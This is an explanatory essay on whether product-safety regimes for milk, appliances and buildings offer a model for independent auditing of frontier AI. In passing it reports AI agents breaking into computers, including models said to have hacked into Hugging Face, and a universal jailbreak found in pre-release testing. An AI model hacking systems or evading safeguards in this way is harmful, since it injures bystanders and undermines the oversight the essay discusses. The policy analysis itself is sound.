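# Product safety and quality assurance as models for regulating AI

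## How ordinary products are kept safe

Product safety regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and inspections that governments and industries use to try to keep products from injuring people. It covers food, household appliances, toys, medicines, vehicles and buildings. In many of these fields, someone other than the maker examines the product or how it is made, and people who want outsiders to test artificial intelligence (AI) often point to this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The implications of this comparison depend on how ordinary products are checked, and inspectors use quite different methods for a washing machine, a carton of milk and an office building.

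### A washing machine

A manufacturer may build hundreds of thousands of nearly identical washing machines from one new design. Nobody could put every machine through a full set of safety tests, some of which ruin the machine, so a laboratory tests one sample, or a handful, and takes the result to hold for every unit of that design. This method, called a type test, only makes sense if the factory can produce machines that match the sample. That is a fairly safe assumption for steel drums and electric motors, and many laboratories send inspectors to the factory from time to time to confirm it.

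The laboratory tests a product against a specification, a statement of what the product must and must not do that is precise enough to tell a pass from a fail. For a washing machine, this is a published safety standard, which committees of engineers from manufacturers, laboratories and public agencies write and revise under bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard limits how much current may leak into the metal casing, for instance, and forbids a door that opens while the drum spins at speed. A technician with the right instruments can check each requirement, a process called verification. When a sample fails, the laboratory withholds its mark of approval and the manufacturer reworks the design, usually before anyone has bought the product. In the United States, much of the pressure to get the mark comes from large retailers, which seldom stock an electrical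 appliance without one.

Validation means checking that a product that meets its specification also does what its users and the public need. A washing machine could meet every requirement of its standard and still shake itself apart while washing a waterproof bedspread, if the committee that wrote the standard had not considered such loads. Verification cannot catch this problem because it only checks whether the product meets the specification.

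Some defects are discovered only after a product is sold. American manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, as soon as they learn of a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. In November 2016, Samsung recalled about 2.8 million top-loading washing machines in the United States because the top could come off during the spin cycle. Collecting reports of harm and acting on them, such as by recalling products, is called post-market surveillance. People injured by a faulty product can also sue the maker, and the prospect of paying damages (liability) gives the maker a financial reason to test well.

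### A carton of milk

Regulators control how farms and dairies produce milk, and take samples to check whether the controls are working. A type test would be of little use because milk comes from many herds, varies with the season and the health of the cows, and spoils. A clean carton on Monday is little evidence that Thursday's will be clean.

The American standard is FDA's *Grade "A" Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* (2023), a model regulation of about 400 pages that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revises with state officials and the dairy industry. The federal government issued the first version in 1924, and the 2023 edition is the thirty-third revision. FDA has little power to enforce the ordinance, which becomes binding when a state adopts it. States may adopt it edition by edition. For example, North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1083* (2025) is a bill to replace the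 2019 edition with the 2023 edition in the state's dairy law. More amendments were accepted in 2025, and Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *2025 PMO Changes* (2025) summarizes them for local dairies.

Much of the ordinance concerns quality assurance, which means managing how people design and make a product so that defects are unlikely to arise. Milking barns must have floors of concrete or a similarly impervious material, and at least ten foot-candles of light in the working areas. Farmers must keep pigs and poultry out of the place where they milk. State inspectors visit each ordinary milk plant at least every three months and each farm at least every six, intervals that FDA describes as a legal minimum and not a desirable frequency. They watch the heating step with particular care. The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *2025 Branch Activity Summary* (2025) records 2,193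 checks of pasteurizing equipment by state inspectors that year.

Quality control, by contrast, means inspecting finished units or batches and rejecting the bad ones. Dairies do this with raw milk. Every bulk tanker must be tested for animal drug residues before the plant processes the load, and if the test is positive, none of the load can be used for human consumption (Natzke, *Milk drug residue incidence drops for fourth straight year*). In the year to September 2025, 206 of the more than 3.2 million tankers tested were positive, or one in 15,860 (Jonker, 2026, *Responsible antibiotic use remains the focus*). Jonker writes for the milk producers' federation, but the numbers come from a national database that FDA set up with the conference of regulators and dairy companies behind the ordinance.

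State officials sample the finished product much less. They must take at least four samples of each pasteurized product from each plant in any six months. Four samples can show whether the process has drifted, but they are too few to find individual bad cartons, since a plant may fill many thousands a day. The penalties suit this purpose because they depend on repeated high counts. If two of a plant's last four bacterial counts exceed the limit, the state sends a written notice and takes another sample within 21 days. If three of the last five exceed it, the state suspends the plant's permit or goes to court.

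The Alabama Administrative Code gives an example of enforcement for milk with a limit of 20,000 bacteria per millilitre. A plant already under notice has a count of 9,000 on April 2, 2013, which requires no action. On April 19 the count is 51,000, the third result in five to exceed the limit. The state may then suspend the plant's permit, or it may hold off, with or without a fine, provided that the milk that exceeds the limit is not sold as Grade A. Four days later, the plant can receive a temporary permit after an inspection, and officials begin sampling its milk more often.

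A single high count therefore has little consequence for a dairy, which is sensible because counts fluctuate. The ordinance is stricter about hazards that a single result can establish. If a laboratory finds an enzyme that proper heating would have destroyed, and poor pasteurization is found to be the cause, nobody may sell the milk involved.

Little milk is usually left to recall after it has been sold, so much depends on tracing. Every carton must identify the plant that pasteurized the milk, and officials also test samples from shops. Public-health agencies count outbreaks of disease. According to the FDA, milk accounted for a quarter of all American outbreaks from infected food and contaminated water in 1938, and the share is now below one per cent. Refrigeration and healthier herds surely deserve some of the credit. Still, the decline is the right kind of validation evidence because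 it measures illness in people rather than bacteria in a laboratory culture, though it took decades to gather.

### A building

An office building is usually the only one of its kind, so nobody can test its strength by loading it until it collapses. Its safety has to be checked on paper and during construction. In the United States a private body, the International Code Council, publishes model building codes, which states and cities adopt with their own changes. An architect or engineer draws up plans, and the local building department checks them against the code before it grants a permit. The approved drawings then serve as the specification for that one building. Inspectors visit at set stages, while they can still see the work, and at the end the department issues a certificate that allows people to move in.

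A building inspector who finds a fault can stop the work and make the builder redo the faulty part. Fixing a foundation is cheap while the trench is still open but ruinously expensive once ten floors stand on it, so inspectors visit in stages. Once the building is in use, inspectors return to check lifts and fire equipment, owners pay for repairs, and the architect, engineer and builder can face claims for years, but there is no equivalent of a recall.

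### Who does the checking

Lawyers and standards bodies use "conformity assessment" to mean any procedure for showing that a product meets the rules that apply to it. The maker can carry it out, and so can a buyer, such as a hotel chain that tries out a washing machine before ordering a thousand. Third-party testing is done by a body that neither makes nor buys the product, such as an independent laboratory. A certification is an outside body's written statement that a product or process meets a standard.

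Outside bodies that test or certify products also have to be checked. Accreditation is official recognition that such a body is competent, and it has to be maintained. Polzin's *Suspension of FDA's Grade "A" Milk Proficiency Testing Program* reports that on April 21, 2025, FDA suspended its annual check on the accuracy of milk laboratories. Routine tests of the milk itself continued, according to Polzin's *Policies and Regulations Governing Milk and Dairy Testing*. *FDA Suspends Milk Quality Testing Amid Health and Human Services Cuts* (Food Safety Magazine, 2025) reports that FDA told the trade press that month it was working to resume the checks. Such a pause weakens the grounds for thinking that a count of 9,000 in one laboratory would also have been about 9,000 in another, though it does not make the milk itself worse.

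Some inspectors work for the industry they inspect. Under the milk ordinance, a state may let a dairy company's employee inspect farms in place of a state official. To test the employee's accuracy, the state first compares their findings with its own on at least 25 randomly chosen farms. The two must agree at least 80 per cent of the time on each item. The licence lasts at most three years.

American law does not require outside testing or certification for a large class of consumer goods. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) divides the products under its safety rules into children's products and "general use" products. General-use products with safety standards include bicycle helmets, power lawn mowers, cigarette lighters and garage-door openers. The manufacturer or importer of such a product may test it in-house and write its own certificate. "Certificate" is the term in US law,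 but "maker's certification" is clearer because no outside body is involved.

The maker's certificate must rest on a test of each product or on a "reasonable testing program". No regulation defines that term for general-use products as a whole. CPSC staff suggest that the program should give a high degree of assurance that products comply, and that its size should depend on how much the product can vary, so a dyed T-shirt needs less testing than a mixture of volatile chemicals. They recommend repeating the tests, typically every year, but the law does not require it. They also advise retesting after any change in design, manufacturing process or source of parts that could affect compliance. A general-use product that no safety rule covers probably needs no certificate.

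For children's products, CPSC requires the maker or importer to have testing done by an outside laboratory that the agency has accepted, of which there are more than 400 worldwide. While production continues, the tests must be repeated at least every one, two or three years, depending on the maker's testing plan. Very small manufacturers can get some relief from outside testing, but CPSC still expects a certificate from them.

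Congress began requiring outside laboratories to test children's products in 2008, after a series of recalls of toys with lead paint had shaken confidence in what makers and importers said about their own goods. This division between children's and general-use products would be hard to defend on the ground that toys are more dangerous than lawn mowers or harder to test. Whoever issues a children's certificate is still responsible for its accuracy, even though a laboratory tested the product. Under CPSC's *General Use Products Certification and Testing*, the maker or importer of general-use goods is likewise legally responsible for the certificate, even if a laboratory helped to draft it.

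### How developers make a learned system

A programmer who creates the control software for a washing machine writes out its rules, such as keeping the door locked while the drum is turning. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead. Hadfield and Clark explain in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that its developers supply a large quantity of data, an objective and a learning algorithm. The objective is a numerical measure of success, such as how well the system predicts the missing part of a text, or how often it gives a picture the same label that a person gave it. The algorithm uses the data to adjust a set of numbers, called parameters, so that the system scores better on the objective. The finished parameters, together with the calculations that use them, are the model. A very small model can be easy to understand. Hadfield and Clark give the example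 of a bank that uses age, gender and credit score to predict whether a borrower will repay. Its model has four parameters, and anyone can see how much weight each fact carries. Large language models, the kind used in chatbots, have billions or even trillions. People chose the data, the objective and the algorithm, but nobody wrote the parameters, and an engineer generally can't point to one of them as a particular rule, such as the one that keeps the washing machine's door locked.

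## The argument from milk, washing machines and vacuum cleaners

People who compare AI with household products usually start from the rules and rarely discuss how developers train a model. For example, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in a BBC podcast released on October 11, 2026, that "your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI". He added that safety rules and inspection apply to every carton of milk in the grocery store.

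### Who makes the comparison

*Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) describes the three measures Smith proposed. The first is an emergency brake for any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. The companies that run the models would control the brake, which would be built into the underlying cloud infrastructure. The second is a legal duty for companies to write incident reports, and to tell the victims when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) breaks into their computers. The third, which Smith called the most important, is for government evaluators to approve frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time) before release.

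The comparison with milk supports some of these demands better than others. Government sign-off resembles the permit that a dairy needs, and more closely resembles the certification of passenger aircraft, which Smith also mentioned. Incident reports resemble the notice that an American manufacturer must give the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a dangerous defect. The emergency brake has no real counterpart for groceries, because a state can stop a dairy from selling more milk but has no need to shut down what people have already bought.

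Smith thinks Britain should lead because he considers its AI Security Institute, a government body, the best in the world at testing models. But the institute gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026), so Britain lacks the legal requirement that Smith wants.

Miles Brundage uses the vacuum cleaner as an example in arguing for outside audits of AI companies, which examine a company's claims, systems and practices using information the public can't see. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for seven years, and in January 2026 launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for these audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes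 Brundage's remark that a vacuum cleaner contains components, such as batteries, that independent laboratories have tested to make sure they won't catch fire. Brundage suggests that existing accounting and testing firms, rather than a government, could audit AI companies, and that the pressure to hire them might come from business customers, insurers or investors as well as from regulation.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, draws on the history of American meatpacking in *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework*. In the late nineteenth century, it writes, shoppers could not tell beef from sludge through a sealed can, and by the time anyone fell ill it was impossible to trace the product. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the packinghouses in 1906, and Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act the same year. Forum AI thinks that AI users are in the shoppers' position,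 since a political bias may surface only after dozens of conversations, and that private certification bodies are best placed to help them. But Congress also passed a Meat Inspection Act in 1906, which put federal inspectors inside the slaughterhouses, so the meatpackers are a better precedent for government inspection than for the kind of private service Forum AI would be well placed to sell.

The comparison with sandwiches is older. Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords on October 24, 2023, that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had said sandwich shops have more regulations on them than AI companies (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in his TED talk *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), given on April 8, 2025, that a sandwich has more regulation than AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute,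 a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave the most detailed version in December 2025. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Tegmark contrasts a new sandwich shop near Times Square, which needs a health inspector to check the kitchen for rats before it sells anything, with a company that wants to release superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, which needs no inspector. Tegmark proposes "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it.

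### The argument in premises

These speakers talk in one-liners and none of them sets out the steps. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. People cannot judge for themselves whether the product is safe.
2. If it is unsafe, it can seriously hurt them.
3. Society requires independent checks on other products of which both these things are true.
4. AI resembles those products in the respects that matter.
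5. Therefore, society should require independent checks on AI.

Few people would dispute the premise about judging safety. Users cannot inspect billions of parameters, just as shoppers cannot count the bacteria in milk. The premise about harm is also sound, but it is too narrow for AI. Spoiled milk hurts the person who drinks it, but in Smith's example an agent breaks into people's computers, and those people may never have bought anything from the company that made the agent. This matters for Brundage's hope that customers will demand audits. Retailers insist on a safety mark for washing machines partly because a faulty machine would harm their customers. Bystanders have no such bargaining power, so they depend more on insurers, courts and regulators.

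The premise that society requires independent checks holds for milk and children's toys, but not for the many general-use products that American makers may certify themselves. Brundage's remark is consistent with this, because he said only that independent laboratories test the batteries, not that the law requires it. But a critic could ask why, if American law lets the maker of a power lawn mower test its own product, it should not let OpenAI do the same.

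### Parity, independence and feasibility

One problem with the comparison is that speakers use it to support three separate conclusions and shift between them. The first is that AI has too little regulation compared with ordinary products (parity), the second is that someone other than the developer should check it (independence), and the third is that people already know how to do such checks (feasibility).

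The argument for parity requires the premise about harm and the factual claim that AI has fewer or weaker rules. Tegmark reasons that if even a sandwich shop must admit an inspector, a company whose product could do vastly more damage should certainly have to. This is an *a fortiori* argument, from a weaker case to a stronger one. It relies more on the difference in danger than on any similarity between AI and sandwiches, so Bengio can use the sandwich line and also hold, as The Logic reports, that policymakers should not treat AI as just another product.

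Parity assumes that the familiar product has about the right amount of regulation. Someone who thought sandwich shops were inspected too much could restore parity by cutting their inspections. Of the examples, milk best supports this assumption, because its share of disease outbreaks fell so far over the decades of regulation. The usual replies to parity are weaker than they look. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet observes in *Why is AI so unregulated* that common reasons for not regulating AI, such as that technology is usually good on balance or that governments may regulate it badly, apply to almost everything else that governments regulate. The blogger guesses that AI escapes regulation because regulating the motion of numbers on computers feels unnatural to most people, which would make the gap a habit that nobody has really defended.

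The case for independence requires the premises about judging safety and about harm. It also requires a premise missing from the numbered list, that a maker's judgment of its own product is not reliable enough. Brundage and Forum AI both supply it by saying that AI companies should not grade their own homework. With that premise, the argument would be just as strong if dairies had never been inspected. The lawn mower example does little to weaken the argument, since it shows only that legislators sometimes accept a maker's word, perhaps because lawsuits and retailers keep the maker honest.

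Users' ignorance and the risk of harm give no reason to think that a good test for AI is feasible. The comparison with milk and washing machines supports feasibility only if AI resembles them in whatever makes their tests informative. Laboratories that test washing machines rely on matching machines and a written standard, and dairy inspectors rely on known hazards that can be counted. It is an open question whether anything similar is true of a learned system, whose parameters nobody wrote, and the comparison alone cannot settle it.

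Smith came close to claiming that this kind of assurance is feasible for AI when he said, "We know how to do this for other products." He added that people should build on that knowledge and think about how to apply it to AI, which concedes that some work remains. Brundage and colleagues are more explicit about what remains. They define four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, from the best of current practice to an audit that could rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.

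The exchange in the House of Lords is an example of people confusing the conclusions. Clement-Jones was arguing for parity. The government's spokesman replied that regulation would be premature because nobody yet understood the risks or potential of AI well enough, which is an objection to feasibility. Both could have been right, because a government can have too few rules for a technology and still not know which ones to write. In that position, it should probably gather the missing knowledge, for instance by requiring companies to report what goes wrong.

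Tegmark ran into the same difficulty with another comparison. In Semafor's interview *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, he pointed to biosafety laboratories, where governments closely oversee research on dangerous viruses. The interviewer objected that a virus had leaked from a laboratory anyway (a disputed account of how COVID-19 began). Tegmark answered that this called for even stronger rules, and that copying the biologists would still be a step in the right direction for AI. His answer is a fair defence of parity, but it doesn't support feasibility. If the oversight of laboratories really did fail, it is weak evidence that anyone knows how to oversee something harder.

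### Whether milk has more rules than AI

Whether the factual claim behind parity is true depends on the country. In the United States it is true of rules written specifically for AI safety. Kahn reported in January 2026 that the country had no federal regulation of AI, and in October Smith was still describing the White House accord with AI companies as a voluntary pledge that was no longer enough. California requires frontier developers to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks, but this is weaker than the milk ordinance, which involves regular inspections. Britain also relies on voluntary agreements, although its AI minister has told Reuters that the government would consider regulating advanced models if those agreements proved insufficient.

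The claim is much harder to defend in the European Union, which has a long statute on the subject, the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that the Act already requires providers of the most capable models to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Smith's demand for incident reports is therefore partly law in Europe, although reporting to a regulator is not the same as warning the victim. The institute also thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be limiting its effect. Other parts of the Act do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

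All the rules counted so far mention AI, but general law also applies to AI companies, as it does to dairies, and some of the industry's sharpest critics insist on this. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in November that frontier models "are not exempt from the laws already on the books", though she also wants Congress to add to those laws. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that the threat of lawsuits deters companies every day from building dangerous products, partly because investors will not fund a product that carries high liability. She suspects AI companies of asking for a special regulator because a new regime is easier to control than the old laws. On Teachout's view, the slogan that AI has no rules is inaccurate and also helps the companies, because it makes a new regime look necessary, and that regime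 may come with immunity from existing law.

Even an accurate count of rules would be a poor measure of safety. Much of the milk ordinance's length, down to its rules on barn lighting and pigs, reflects how well people understand milk. A law that only barred releasing a frontier model without a government's consent would be a single rule, but it would constrain a developer far more than the whole ordinance constrains a dairy. Better questions are whether anyone outside the company must examine the product before people use it, whether that outsider can stop the sale, whether the company must report harm, and who pays for the harm. Smith's slogan is fair about compulsory outside checks before release, where the United States and Britain do treat milk more strictly than frontier models.

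### How to judge an analogy

An argument from analogy infers that what is true of a familiar case is also true of a less familiar case that shares some of its features. The number of shared features matters very little. A similarity is relevant if it helps explain why the conclusion holds in the familiar case. Milk and chatbots both come in several brands and are popular with children, but neither similarity bears on whether chatbots should be inspected. States inspect dairies because people who drink milk cannot see bacteria and would find out about them too late. Users of an AI model are in much the same position, so the analogy is a good one on this point.

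Differences between AI and these products also matter only if they are relevant to the argument. It doesn't matter that milk is a liquid and a model is a set of numbers. It does matter that an AI company can change the model or the software around it at any time, whereas a washing machine stays as it left the factory. Brundage and colleagues warn that, for this reason, an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. But the same difference can weaken one conclusion and strengthen another. Such changes make a single test before sale less informative, which weakens the case for feasibility. They also make it harder for users to know what they are getting, which strengthens the case for outside monitoring on their behalf.

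Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, took a similar line in October 2023. He said that none of the regulatory analogies for AI was "directly applicable" but that existing institutions offered valuable lessons, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023). This is sensible, but it leaves open which institutions to learn from, and that choice largely determines what kind of regulation the lessons support.

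### Electricity and tigers

An analogy can mislead even when no important differences are found, if another familiar case fits equally well and supports a different conclusion. In *AI Is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law, surveys 55 analogies for AI and what each implies for policy. He also describes cases in which the choice of analogy influenced how courts and legislators regulated the internet, and warns against adopting an analogy without reflection.

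One rival view treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* describes how critics in industry and academia used this idea against President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They saw AI as fundamentally neutral, usable for good or ill, and concluded that regulators should get the best models into more hands and deal with harm by strengthening defences where AI could help an attacker. Power stations don't have to prove that their current will never run a dangerous machine. Inspectors check the wiring and appliances, and the police deal with people who misuse them. If a model is like the current, then Smith's sign-off before release puts the check in the wrong place.

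The comparison with electricity explains well why so much depends on use. It works less well for agents that do things nobody asked for, because electricity does not act on its own. In *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) starts from such incidents and compares AI to a tiger. He points out that when a tiger escapes and mauls someone, the keeper is strictly liable, meaning that the keeper must pay however careful they were. Congress has also banned private ownership of tigers outside accredited zoos, with an exception for some existing owners. Product testing plays little part, because nobody approves tigers for sale by testing a sample.

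Solove's comparison avoids the feasibility problem, since a court can make a keeper pay for a tiger's attack even if nobody knows how to test a tiger. But payment comes only after the attack, and Solove himself quotes a warning in the securities filing of Anthropic, another leading AI developer, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A keeper also has little control over a tiger's temperament, whereas an AI developer chooses the data and the objective that shape a model and so, like a dairy, has a chance to find and fix faults before anyone is hurt.

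## Why someone other than the maker should do the testing

An AI developer that could find faults before release may have reasons not to look very hard. A developer that does look hard has trouble proving it to anyone else. The economist George Akerlof showed how much damage this lack of proof can do in a 1970 paper about used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. (A lemon is American slang for a bad car.)

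### How hidden faults drive out good products

Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and half are lemons. Buyers value a good car at $10,000 and a lemon at $4,000. Owners won't sell a good car for less than $8,000 or a lemon for less than $2,000. If everyone could tell the cars apart, both kinds would sell, because every car is worth $2,000 more to a buyer than to its owner.

Now suppose that only the owners know which cars are lemons. To a buyer, a car picked at random is worth on average

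½ × $10,000 + ½ × $4,000 = $7,000

so nobody offers more than $7,000. Owners of good cars want $8,000 and keep them. Buyers realize that only lemons are left, and their offers fall to $4,000. The good cars have disappeared from the market although people wanted to buy them at a price their owners would have accepted. With these values, good cars stay on sale only if they make up at least two-thirds of the total.

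A mechanic whom buyers trust can fix this market by inspecting cars for $500 each. The owner of a good car pays the fee, gets a certificate and sells the car for up to $10,000, which leaves up to $9,500. The owner of a lemon would waste $500. Buyers soon infer that a car without a certificate is a lemon, so sellers of good cars get them tested even if no law requires it.

Certification fixes the market only if the mechanic is strict enough. If the mechanic mistakenly passes half the lemons, it is worth it for a lemon's owner to pay the $500 fee and try. Out of 100 cars, 50 good ones and 25 lemons then get certificates, so a certified car is worth only $8,000 on average. After the fee, the owner of a good car is left with $7,500 and withdraws it from sale again.

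Brundage and colleagues apply this reasoning to frontier AI, arguing that responsible developers pay for safety work while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost. The analogy is imperfect because customers quickly notice if a chatbot is slow or bad at arithmetic, and safety is the main thing they cannot see. The likely result is that careful companies stay in the market but all companies spend less on precautions that no customer will pay for.

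The quality of AI is harder for buyers to judge than that of used cars. Someone who buys a defective used car usually finds out within months, and the seller's reputation suffers. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, treat the capabilities of AI models as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality buyers can't readily judge even after using it. Reputation does little to discipline the seller of such a good, because customers may never learn that they had grounds for complaint.

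### Bystanders and the developer's own judgment

The trusted mechanic succeeds without any law because a bad car harms its buyer, who will pay to avoid one. Suppose instead that a lemon's only defect is exhaust that poisons the neighbours. Selfish buyers would then pay as much for a lemon as for a good car, even if they knew from a perfect certificate which was which, so no owner would spend $500 on a certificate.

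Some of the harm from AI, like the exhaust, falls on bystanders. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI confirmed its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hidden quality is a good reason to make outside tests available, but harm to bystanders is the better reason to make them compulsory. As Brundage and colleagues point out, some developers don't prioritize selling to businesses or even releasing products, so customers have little influence over them.

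A separate argument is that the developer has a conflict of interest, which would matter even if only customers were at risk. The company racing to release a model also decides whether it is too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They also worry about groupthink, in which honest colleagues talk each other out of their doubts. An outside tester is less exposed to both problems, and can compare developers if it works with several.

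There is some direct evidence that outside testers help. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. This evidence doesn't show how many of those problems the developers would have caught anyway.

### What happened in other industries

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the best-known American product tester, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Brundage and colleagues report that its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. They take UL as evidence that companies will pay for certification if people avoid products without it, but add that many industries still needed legal mandates to get every company to take part.

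UL's customers are also the companies it judges, which creates a conflict of interest. Having many customers probably helps, because UL would lose far more if retailers stopped trusting its mark than if it failed one manufacturer's toaster.

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that rates products for its subscribers, buys its test products anonymously and at retail, so a manufacturer cannot pay for a good result or send a specially prepared sample. However, this means it can test only what a shopper can buy, and only once it is on sale.

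An anonymous tester can subscribe to a chatbot in the same way. For some purposes this is better than official access. For example, a criminal might split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. To find out whether the company would notice, a tester must not get special treatment. But such a test may break the company's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who do it in good faith. A subscription also doesn't give testers access to models that the company has not released or uses only internally.

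The Boeing 737 MAX is the usual example of the danger of letting makers certify their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs, delegated much of its work to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency's interests. By the time of the 737 MAX, Brundage and colleagues report, Boeing was certifying 96 per cent of the parts itself. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management and 29 per cent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

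The 96 per cent figure is weaker evidence against delegation than it seems, because commercial flying became very safe during the decades when the FAA delegated some certification. The surveys are more informative, since they suggest that delegation went wrong because the people acting for the regulator worked for managers whose schedule they could disrupt. American dairies also supply some of their own farm inspectors, but the state first tests each employee's accuracy.

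A tester from outside the company can still have strong reasons not to upset it. The energy company Enron, whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, had a formally independent auditor, Arthur Andersen, with access to its confidential accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An honest report would have put both sums at risk, and the consulting meant that Andersen was sometimes auditing arrangements it had helped to design.

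### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues draw on these cases to define frontier AI auditing. In their definition, outsiders with deep but secure access to non-public information check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Checking claims alone would not be enough, because a company that claimed only to have thought about safety before a launch could easily pass.

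The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The auditors would mostly be private organizations under public oversight, because governments struggle to match the industry's salaries and speed.

The paper draws on finance and aviation to argue that auditors need protection from conflicts of interest. It takes the idea of layered checks from food safety, where one tester may catch contamination that another missed. It also borrows penetration testing from computer security, where companies hire experts to attack their systems as real intruders would, because intruders don't follow a checklist. Nuclear power and aviation show that investigators have to examine the organization as well as the machine. The inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, for example, blamed both the reactor's design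 and a long series of human errors and broken rules.

Companies can also gain from outside testing, because one company's unsafe product can make buyers distrust its competitors. In 2008 a Chinese manufacturer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical, and thousands of babies went to hospital. Chinese shoppers distrusted domestic milk for at least a decade, including milk from companies that had done nothing wrong.

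Brundage and colleagues compared outside testing as it stood in January 2026 with their goal on nine dimensions, and it fell short on all of them. Most testers had no more access than an ordinary user, and those who had access to a model before release rarely had it for more than a few weeks. They could apply only a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams, whereas the goal is to match or exceed other safety-critical industries. Each test covered a single point in time and usually measured what one model could do. A proper audit would cover the whole company and continue as its systems changed.

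The terms of testing were also poor. Only some developers took part, under confidential contracts negotiated one by one, and the results reached the public inconsistently. A tester who embarrassed a company might not be invited back. Under the proposal, every frontier developer would accept audits on standard terms, the reports would be published, and auditors would keep their income and access whatever they found. A small group of specialist nonprofits and government institutes would have to grow into a mature profession.

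This is an ambitious list. Several of the paper's authors would benefit from it because they work for organizations that test AI or certify products, including UL's commercial arm. They would want an auditor to disclose such an interest, though it doesn't refute their argument.

### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

Four kinds of outsider now test frontier models or are about to, but none has a building inspector's power to stop the work.

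| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | The company, by agreeing to take part | Models before release, under voluntary agreements | None |
| CAISSI, the US government's testing centre | US government | The company, by agreeing to take part | Models up to 30 days before release, if the company submits them | None of its own |
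| Private evaluators | Donors and AI companies | The company, unless they use public products | Depends on the contract | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | The company | No public terms yet | None under the accord |

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Gadinis (2026) notes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the institute published the result. Like Consumer Reports, the institute can embarrass a company but can't forbid anything. Private evaluators sometimes get early access too. The nonprofit METR had access to unreleased models at four companies for a month in spring 2026.

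The American centre is much weaker. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

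Keeping the results from the public undermines much of the purpose of an outside test. A developer can still fix what CAISSI finds, but buyers who never see the results can't use them to tell a careful company from a careless one. According to the same story, American car buyers are better served because the government crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would move there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.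 So far there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but it would be hard for outsiders to tell because the reports are unpublished.

The table also understates what the US government can do. The testing framework that followed a June 2026 executive order is voluntary. But Forlini reports that in the same month the government used export controls to effectively take two of Anthropic's models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they became available.

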